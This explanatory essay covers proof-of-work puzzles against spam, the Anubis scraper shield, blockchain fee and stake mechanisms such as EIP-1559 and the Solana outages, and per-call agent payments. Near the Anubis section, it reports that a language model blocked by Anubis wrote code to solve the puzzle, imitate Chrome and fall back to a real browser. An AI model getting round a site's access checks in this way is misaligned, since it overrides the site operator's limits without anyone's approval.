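Each bit of the hash is zero half the time, so a try has a 1 in 2<sup>k</sup> chance of producing the k zero bits required, and the sender needs 2<sup>k</sup> tries on average. With k = 20, that is 1,048,576 tries, or about a second for a computer that makes a million a second. Each extra bit doubles the sender's work, while the recipient still computes one hash.

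The actual time depends on luck, and about one answer in seven takes more than twice the average. Sixteen smaller puzzles with k = 16 need the same total number of tries on average, but the time varies much less.

An attacker could also spend a year preparing answers that all carry the same future date, then send more than 31 million messages that day. To prevent this, Back suggests including something unpredictable in the puzzle, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

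### A limit on computers instead of names

If each message requires a puzzle that takes one second to solve, a computer that solves them one at a time can send at most 86,400 messages a day, however many names it uses. An owner can therefore send more messages by adding computers, but not by registering more agents. Back expects a busy server that requires puzzles to divide its connections roughly in proportion to users' processing power.

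Proof of work caps the speed of a loop. If each of the 100 agents in the earlier loop with a gain of two had its own computer, together they could send 100 messages a second, the same as under the rate cap. Replies whose puzzles were still unsolved would queue. The shop and the carrier would take 11 seconds per message instead of ten and still exchange more than 7,800 messages a day.

The carrier could end their loop by doubling the work required for each new message about the same parcel. If the work for the first message took a thousandth of a second, the 21st would take about 18 minutes and the 28th more than a day and a half. But the earlier cap of 30 messages per parcel would also end the loop, without the wasted computation.

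### The 2004 calculation

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 from it. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds to solve would prevent this.

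But the rate would probably rise if spam became scarce. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and some advertisers could still afford that. If three emails in 100,000 led to a sale, the advertiser would pay about $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer needs to send only 2,000 emails a day per machine, so the puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton thought spammers were more likely to infect other people's computers with viruses and send spam from those. Reducing spam to one percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each of a million hijacked machines to 250 emails a day. At that limit, the puzzle for each email must take 346 seconds to solve.

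The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. To find out how many senders were far above the average, Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per machine | 2,000 emails a day | 250 emails a day |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
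| Customers who send too much in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who send too much in an hour | 5% | 13% |

The percentages in the first column allow for legitimate senders having computers four times slower than the spammers'. The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of emails and switch it off, while a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring the same amount of computation for every email couldn't work unless spammers needed to send many orders of magnitude more email than everyone else.

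### A lower price for a good record

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that the puzzle doesn't have to be equally hard for every email. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new internet address has to solve a 350-second puzzle for each of its first 14 emails, and a ten-second puzzle for each email after that. If a filter classifies an email as spam, the next 14 each require a 350-second puzzle again.

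A simulation of this scheme used a filter that recognises 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags one percent of legitimate email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds of computing time per email, and legitimate senders spent 52. The legitimate average is five times the lower work requirement because each false alarm raises the requirement for 14 emails. Even so, a computer could send more than 1,600 legitimate emails a day.

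The scheme has to recognise senders, so it gives up the main advantage of proof of work. A new address must do about 82 minutes of computation to qualify for less work per message, a barrier to new identities much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. The scheme also relies on a very good filter. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average user received 80 spam emails a day. A filter that caught 99 percent of them would let through less than one a day, which would nearly solve the recipient's problem without any puzzles.

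In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring proof of work only for emails that a filter has already flagged as suspicious. According to a CircleID review of Liu and Camp's paper, Dwork herself had come to agree that hijacked computers made proof of work unusable against spam.

### Anubis and the AI scrapers

Proof of work returned in January 2025, when the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a program that protects websites from scrapers collecting text for AI companies. Iaso wrote it after scrapers overloaded her server. By that summer, people had downloaded it nearly 200,000 times, and its users included UNESCO and the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*.

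Anubis sits between a website and its visitors. According to Help Net Security's *Anubis* (2025), it sends the visitor's browser a puzzle like Hashcash's, and a correct answer earns a pass for later requests. The pass lasts a week by default. Because the browser solves one puzzle per pass rather than one per page, a scraper that reads 100,000 pages on one pass does no more proof of work than a person who reads one.

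In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy calculated how much computing this requires of a scraper. The default puzzle takes about 65,000 tries, and a free Google virtual machine could make roughly two million a second. Even if each of the project's 11,508 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) represented a protected website, that machine could solve enough puzzles for a week's access to all of them in about six minutes.

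However, scrapers often spread their requests over many internet addresses and may need a pass for each. In a forum thread where Philpax and others discussed Ormandy's article, a website operator reported more than a million requests from over 500,000 addresses. Someone in the thread also argued that puzzles strengthen ordinary per-address limits by adding work each time a scraper switches addresses. But Zakaria (2026) estimates in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* that a fast program needs only about 1.3 milliseconds to solve the default puzzle. At that speed, one computer could solve 500,000 puzzles in about 11 minutes.

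Anubis also needs rules for which programs to challenge. In August 2026, Magnus Viernickel, who works on the Haskell programming language's servers, found that a scraper had got past it without solving a challenge. Anubis mainly challenges programs that claim to be browsers and blocks known bots by name, but its list spelled this bot's name with a capital letter in the wrong place. In about a day, requests under that name had come from 1.4 million addresses in 225 countries. Blocking the name drastically reduced the load.

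### Scrapers that pay

Kernel.org, the Linux kernel archive, blocked scrapers' individual addresses and then whole networks. The scrapers responded by using millions of home and mobile connections, according to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*. Kernel.org's administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, then announced that the site would use proof of work, starting at a difficulty of four leading zeros. Anubis, the proof-of-work software, counts hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so every extra zero makes the puzzle 16 times as hard.

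This worked for a while. Later, Ryabitsev-Prime reported evidence that bots were solving puzzles with five zeros, and that six made the site usable only for "extremely patient people". Zakaria's estimates of computing speed show why raising the difficulty favours the bots. The last row applies the same speeds to six zeros:

| Leading zeros | Average tries | Fast program | JavaScript in a browser |
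|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.0013 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds |

According to Borisov, in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, Kernel.org is now considering offering fewer pages for scrapers to visit and restricting resource-intensive actions by anonymous users. GNOME reported good results with Anubis but has since replaced it with a commercial service from Fastly.

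Anubis probably worked at first because many scrapers couldn't run the puzzle, not because it took too much computation. Techaro's notice to visitors, *Making sure you're not a bot!*, calls the puzzle a "placeholder" that allows time to develop better ways of recognising automated browsers.

Agents can get past this obstacle without their owners' help. Zakaria asked a language model to read a discussion on a kernel.org mailing list, and Anubis blocked the model. The model then wrote a program that solves the puzzle directly, imitates the way Chrome connects, and opens a real browser if everything else fails.

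### Compared with the cost of writing a message

At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 a day for a computer, a one-second puzzle costs about a thousandth of a cent. A language model's reply, at the two cents assumed earlier, costs about 1,700 times as much. The puzzle would have to take almost half an hour to cost as much as the reply. Any puzzle short enough for a person to put up with therefore adds a negligible amount to the cost of a message that an agent composes with a large model.

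The cost of proof of work matters more to programs that send messages without using a model than to those that use one. A spammer who earns 0.005 cents per email would lose almost a quarter of that to a one-second puzzle. Proof of work is therefore a better defence against mass copies of one advertisement than against agents that write to each recipient individually.

How long a puzzle must take to deter a sender also depends on how much the sender earns per message. The spam account in the previous section earned a tenth of a cent per message after the cost of writing it. Its owner would make a profit if the puzzle took less than about 86 seconds, and a fraudster who earned ten cents a message would make a profit even if it took two hours.

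One forum user discusses an estimate that a large model uses 0.0022 kilowatt-hours of energy to read a long web page. That is about a sixth of an iPhone 15 Pro's battery charge. The phone would have to work on a proof-of-work puzzle at full power for more than ten minutes to use as much.

### Slow devices and wasted energy

Computers differ far more in speed than people do in how many messages they need to send. Laurie and Clayton noted that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a fast PC in 2004 could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer. Puzzles that depend on memory instead of processor speed can reduce the gap to about a factor of four. Anubis's puzzle depends on the processor, and Zakaria estimates that a browser solves it 100 times more slowly than a program written to solve it. In a reply to Ryabitsev, one user complained that a ThinkPad laptop had once taken over three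 minutes.

Visitors whose software doesn't run JavaScript, including users of text browsers and some screen readers, can't solve the puzzle. The project's page, *Anubis*, warns that the puzzle may also keep out useful bots, such as the Internet Archive's, unless the website's operator exempts them.

Anubis wastes little energy. Zakaria estimates that if visitors solved ten million puzzles a day, they would use about 20 megawatt-hours a year and spend some 230 years of human time a year waiting. Puzzles strong enough to stop spam would have used far more energy. At 346 seconds per email, an average computer sending 60 emails a day would have needed almost six hours of computation. With Laurie and Clayton's figures of 120 watts per computer and 260 million computers, the total is about 180 gigawatt-hours a day, the output of seven or eight large power stations. Dwork and Naor already regretted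 that the calculation serves no other purpose and hoped that someone would invent a useful one.

### Puzzles that test who is solving them

A correct Hashcash answer shows that somebody spent computing time, but not whether a person or an agent sent the message. A CAPTCHA is meant to distinguish people from computers with a task that is easy for people and hard for computers, such as typing a distorted word. Ormandy observes that the Anubis puzzle is the reverse, trivial for a computer and impossible for a person to solve by hand. Moltbook's disguised arithmetic problems test for agents, on the assumption that a language model can understand them and a simple script can't.

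Such tests can also put a price on each message. *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* (Camp and Liu, 2012) counts tests for humans as proof of work because they take effort. At an assumed wage of $2 an hour, a CAPTCHA that takes a worker ten seconds costs about half a cent, hundreds of times as much as a one-second Hashcash puzzle. But that price holds only while no program can solve the test more cheaply. A test for agents has the same weakness, since a person with a script can pass each question to a cheap model and post the answer.

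## Blockchain fees and stake as limits on automated traffic

Proof of work makes senders use computing time, while a blockchain can charge them money. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers with different owners keep in identical copies. Anyone can open new accounts almost for free, and no authority checks who owns them, so Douceur's result applies and a cap per account would be easy to evade.

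The computers that run a blockchain have to limit traffic because each of them processes every transaction. They can check how much an account pays and holds, so blockchains ration capacity by price or by stake. Stake is assets locked in the blockchain that give their holder a say in running it. Opening 1,000 accounts gives an owner no more money to spend or stake.

### How Ethereum's price follows its traffic

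Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, groups transactions into blocks. It measures computation in units called gas, and a simple transfer takes 21,000. Users used to bid for space in each block and had to guess what others would offer. On August 5, 2021, Ethereum adopted EIP-1559 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559), which sets a base fee per unit of gas that every transaction has to pay. A block can hold up to twice a target amount of gas, and the fee changes after each block:

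new base fee = old base fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) ÷ target)

The target was initially 15 million gas. A full block of 30 million raises the fee by 12.5 percent, a block of 18 million raises it by 2.5 percent, and an empty block lowers it by 12.5 percent. Six full blocks in a row double the fee, and 25 raise it 19-fold. At one block every 13 seconds, 25 blocks take less than six minutes.

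In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, Roughgarden (2020) calculated the cost of deliberately filling every block, starting from a very low fee. Doing so for five minutes would cost about 1.9 ether, Ethereum's currency, or some $1,100 at the time. Thirty minutes would cost about 275,000 ether, or $165 million, which is over 140,000 times as much.

Short bursts are much cheaper because blocks can temporarily grow. In one of Roughgarden's examples, demand doubles for six blocks. With fixed-size blocks, the price that matches demand to capacity would jump from 33 to 117. Under EIP-1559, larger blocks absorb much of the extra demand, and the fee peaks at 62. But Roughgarden warns that no fee system can keep space cheap for long when demand far exceeds capacity.

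Users state the most they will pay, and their transactions wait while the fee is above that maximum. Suppose the growing loop among 100 agents ran on Ethereum, filled every block, and each agent would pay up to 100 times the initial fee. The fee would pass that maximum after 40 full blocks, in under nine minutes. The agents' transactions would then wait until the fee fell, so the loop would continue at roughly the target rate until the agents ran out of money. Until then, the fee would shut out everyone who wasn't willing to pay almost 100 times the initial fee.

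### Why Ethereum destroys the fee

Ethereum destroys, or "burns", the base fee, and the miner (the 2021 term for whoever assembled a block) receives only a tip. If miners kept the base fee, they could secretly refund part of it to users, and the official price would no longer restrain anyone. Burning also makes fake traffic expensive, because a miner who fills a block with invented transactions loses the base fee on each one.

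Roughgarden proves that miners can't gain by adding fake transactions, and that miners and users can't gain together through private deals. Users normally do best by stating the true maximum they would pay and adding a small tip. But if demand rises so suddenly that even a full block can't hold everyone willing to pay the base fee, users have to outbid each other with tips.

*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) points out that the result about miners assumes they are short-sighted. A miner who planned ahead could publish an empty block to lower the next fee. Roughgarden estimates that a cartel would need more than half of all mining power to manipulate the fee significantly, since the other miners could offset each empty block with a full one.

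### When the price oscillates

The base fee is part of a feedback loop. Traffic in one block changes the fee, which then affects traffic in the next block. The fee can overcorrect, like the agent that started too many servers because its reports came late.

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with steady demand. A block holds 1,000 transactions, the target is 500, and 3,000 users arrive for each block, with maximum prices spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would attract exactly 500 of them, but the fee keeps swinging above and below that level. At 210 the block is full, so the fee rises to 236, which nobody will pay. The next block is therefore empty, and the fee falls to 207.

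The fee settles if each adjustment is small enough compared with the differences between users' maximum prices. Suppose just enough transactions arrive to fill a maximum-size block. By the formula of Leonardos and colleagues, the fee then settles with steps of one eighth if users' maximum prices are spread evenly over at least 7 percent either side of the middle. For any step size, however, some pattern of demand makes the fee mathematically chaotic and so unpredictable in practice. The fee still stays within 12.5 percent of the price that would hit the target, but blocks can swing between full and empty.

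This gets worse when more users have similar maximum prices. Thousands of agents running the same software with the same default price limit would be an extreme case, because the fee would admit or exclude them all at once. Their developers could reduce the problem by randomizing the limits, much as jitter spreads out retries.

In *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) found such swings in Ethereum's first weeks under the new system. During 450 blocks of fairly stable demand, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (billionths of an ether), but block sizes jumped between empty and full.

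The base fee also rose too slowly during sudden rushes. On August 14, the average price users offered rose from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks, probably because of a sale of digital collectibles. The base fee would have needed about 30 full blocks to rise by the same factor, so buyers competed with tips. Reijsbergen and colleagues propose adjusting the size of the fee's steps with a version of TCP's rule of small increases and large cuts. In their simulations, the fee then reacted faster to rushes and swung less in quiet periods.

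Ethereum still keeps its long-run average block size close to the target. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the average block is at most about 6 percent above the target, even when the fee is chaotic. The actual excess was 2.9 percent at first and 2.0 percent after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in 2022. The excess arises because a full block and an empty one together multiply the fee by 9/8 × 7/8 = 63/64 rather than leaving it unchanged, so the fee drifts down and attracts slightly more traffic.

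### How bots stopped Solana

Solana is a faster and cheaper blockchain than Ethereum, but in 2021 it had no comparable way to raise transaction fees when demand surged. At noon UTC on September 14, a project called Grape began a first-come, first-served token sale, and bots flooded the network with attempts to buy. Twelve minutes later, Solana stopped finalising blocks. It was offline for 17 hours, according to the Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview*.

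Jump Crypto's *Reflections on Solana's Sept 14 Outage* (2021) reports that some of Solana's computers received more than 300,000 transactions a second. Engineers put the peak load at 400,000, according to Blockworks' *SOL Stumbles as Solana Struggles with Technical Issues*. Solana's own software added to the load. Its validators, the computers that produce blocks and vote on them, take turns as leader. They forwarded leftover transactions to the next leader, while other programs automatically retried failed ones. The queue of forwarded transactions had no maximum length, so it grew until validators ran out of memory and crashed.

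One bot also reserved 18 accounts with each transaction, including one that a large part of the network used. This prevented Solana from processing many unrelated transactions in parallel. Votes competed with the flood for space in blocks, so the validators probably could no longer agree on which blocks were valid. To restart the network, operators holding at least 80 percent of the stake had to bring their validators back online, and a bug made the first attempt fail. The new software limited the rate of forwarding, and Solana later gave votes priority.

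Bots stopped Solana again on April 30, 2022, this time while competing for a new digital collectible. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) gives a peak of six million transactions a second. Individual computers received more than 100 gigabits a second, and the network was down for seven hours. The foundation put the volume at 10,000 percent of September's, or 100 times as much, but six million is only 15 times the 400,000 that Blockworks reported for September.

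The price of the collectible was fixed, so the first bot to get through won, and bots had no incentive to try less often. If a collectible could be resold at a profit of $50 and each attempt cost a hundredth of a cent, a bot could make 1,000 attempts for ten cents. Starting the sale at a high price and lowering it gradually would have removed much of the reason to rush.

### A fee for one busy account

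The Solana Foundation's report describes three changes. One was to adopt QUIC, a protocol Google developed for sending data, which tracks each connection and lets the recipient slow it down. The other two ration capacity, one by price and the other by stake.

Solana users can add a priority fee to a transaction, and the network processes transactions in order of the fee offered per unit of computation. High demand for one account raises the fee only for transactions that change that account, because every transaction lists the accounts it will change and those that change different accounts can run side by side. If bots submit ten seconds of work for a token sale that can use only one second, the highest bidders go first and the rest wait. Someone paying a friend doesn't change the sale's account, so the payment can go into the same block at the ordinary fee. On Ethereum, the same rush would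 raise the base fee for everyone.

### Capacity in proportion to stake

Priority fees determine which transactions a leader processes, but a flood of transactions can overwhelm the leader before it reads the fees. Solana therefore adopted stake-weighted quality of service, which reserves part of the leader's incoming capacity for each validator according to its stake. A validator with 0.5 percent of the stake can send at least 0.5 percent of the packets, and other stakeholders cannot crowd it out completely, even together.

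Suppose a leader accepts 100,000 packets a second. An owner with 0.5 percent of the stake can send 500. If the owner splits the stake equally among ten validators, each can send 50, so the total is still 500. Adding a million accounts with no stake does not raise that total.

Owners gain nothing by splitting their stake only because capacity is exactly proportional to stake. If capacity grew faster than stake, owners would gain by merging. If it grew with the square root of stake, to help smaller holders, splitting a stake into ten would raise the owner's total capacity about 3.2-fold. A service that can't recognise owners therefore can't favour small holders without also rewarding large ones that split their stake.

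The main disadvantage is that access depends on wealth. An owner with 10 percent of the stake gets 20 times the reserved capacity of one with 0.5 percent, regardless of what either sends. During a rush, people without a validator depend on someone else's to pass on their transactions. That intermediary has to divide its share among its customers, perhaps with API keys and quotas, which customers can get around by opening extra accounts. It could also put its own transactions first. The Solana Foundation did not want to use stake to decide which transactions to process first, because anyone can submit a transaction.

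Stake also differs from a fee because sending messages doesn't use it up. A runaway agent with access to the 500 packets a second could keep sending at that rate indefinitely, as it could under an ordinary rate cap.

### Bots that fill cheap blocks

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* explains that fees on Ethereum became too high for many small transactions. Many users moved to rollups, cheaper blockchains that process transactions separately and record summaries on Ethereum. The low fees also let bots search cheaply for profits by trial and error.

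Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in June 2025, examined bots on several rollups that buy a token on one exchange and sell it for more on another. The bots can't see other people's pending trades, so each one keeps sending transactions that check prices as they run and trade only if the prices differ. In one case, a bot earned $0.12 from a trade and paid $0.02 in fees, but it made about 350 failed attempts for every success. It used about 132 million gas per successful trade, roughly 650 times as much as the trade itself needed.

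On the rollup OP Mainnet, such bots used about 57 percent of the gas but paid only 9 percent of the fees. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the rollup Base increased its throughput from 15 million to about 26 million gas a second, and the bots used almost all the increase. Flashbots also found that their constant demand kept fees high enough to rule out some new uses, including tiny payments between agents.

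Bot operators on Base changed the programs they used but often sent the profits to the same address. When Flashbots grouped the programs by that address, two operators accounted for over 80 percent of the spam. A cap on each program would not have limited an operator's total traffic.

These figures depend on Flashbots' definition of spam, which covered any transaction that checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens. A bot could avoid the label by moving a tiny amount. Flashbots also develops the auctions it recommends as a remedy, so it has an interest in the problem. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* found a lower but still large share, about a quarter of the gas on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025.

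If the $0.12 trade was typical, the bot would have lost money once a failed attempt cost more than about 0.03 cents. A minimum fee of a tenth of a cent would have stopped this kind of search without much affecting someone sending $20. But it would not have stopped a bot looking for trades worth $10 each. Flashbots would instead let bots search for trades outside the blockchain and bid openly for a place in the block, so they would no longer need hundreds of attempts.

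### Agents that pay for each call

Agents can already pay each other's services per call. The most widely used system is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase built and launched in May 2025. It uses 402, "Payment Required", a web status code that servers had hardly ever used:

1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a piece of data.
2. The server replies with a 402 and a price.
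3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server, usually with the help of a payment service, checks the payment and has it recorded on a blockchain. It then delivers the data.

a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article by an investment firm, describes sales teams whose agents automatically buy the details of potential customers this way.

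TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* counted 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, or 26 cents each on average. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments, or about 14 cents each, but describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent. Perhaps most payments are tiny and a few large ones raise the average.

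Many x402 payments are not real purchases. According to a16z crypto, one widely reported 30-day figure was $24 million, but only $3 million appeared on blockchains, and $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed wallets that seemed to be paying themselves. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* (2026) reports that the data company Artemis classified an average of 64 percent of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and that the share later fell to the 20 percent range as total traffic declined. Outsiders can't fully check Artemis's estimates because the company keeps its method secret to make it harder to evade.

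A price per call can't prevent this kind of fake traffic, because the owner gets the money back. The owner loses only the blockchain's fee, which is very small on a cheap blockchain.

A price per call works better than a quota per account against spam sent to other people, because spammers can't lower the price by opening more accounts. A charge of one cent would make the spam account from the earlier example unprofitable, but not the fraudster's.

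The effect on a loop depends on where the money goes. The shop and the carrier each send 4,320 messages a day in their exchange about the missing parcel. At one cent a message, and leaving out what their models cost, they would gain or lose the following amounts:

| Who receives the charge | Shop, per day | Carrier, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays the other | $0 | $0 |
| Only the shop pays, and the carrier keeps the money | −$43.20 | +$43.20 |
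| Both pay, and the money is burned | −$43.20 | −$43.20 |

If the shop and the carrier pay each other for messages, the charges cancel out and neither company has a new reason to stop their agents' loop. If only the shop pays, the carrier can recover the cost of its replies. But if the carrier charges three cents a message and each reply costs it two, it earns a cent every time its agent prompts another message by asking whether the shop needs anything else. Burning the fees gives both companies a reason to end the loop, but it also makes useful messages more expensive. Stock exchanges can more safely keep the fees they charge for excess orders because regulators supervise the exchanges.

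Someone also has to notice the charge and act on it. If the shop's agent can refill its wallet automatically, the loop could cost $43.20 a day until somebody checks the account.

A prepaid session avoids this. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), launched by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo in March 2026, offers such sessions. MPP is still small, with about 115,000 payments worth $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa. Dune's *Agentic payments* explains that customers can either pay for each request on a blockchain or lock up a deposit there while the service counts their use off the blockchain. With a $1 deposit and a price of one cent per message, the shop's agent could send 100 messages. At three a minute, the loop would end after about 33 minutes, unless the agent was allowed to pay another deposit.
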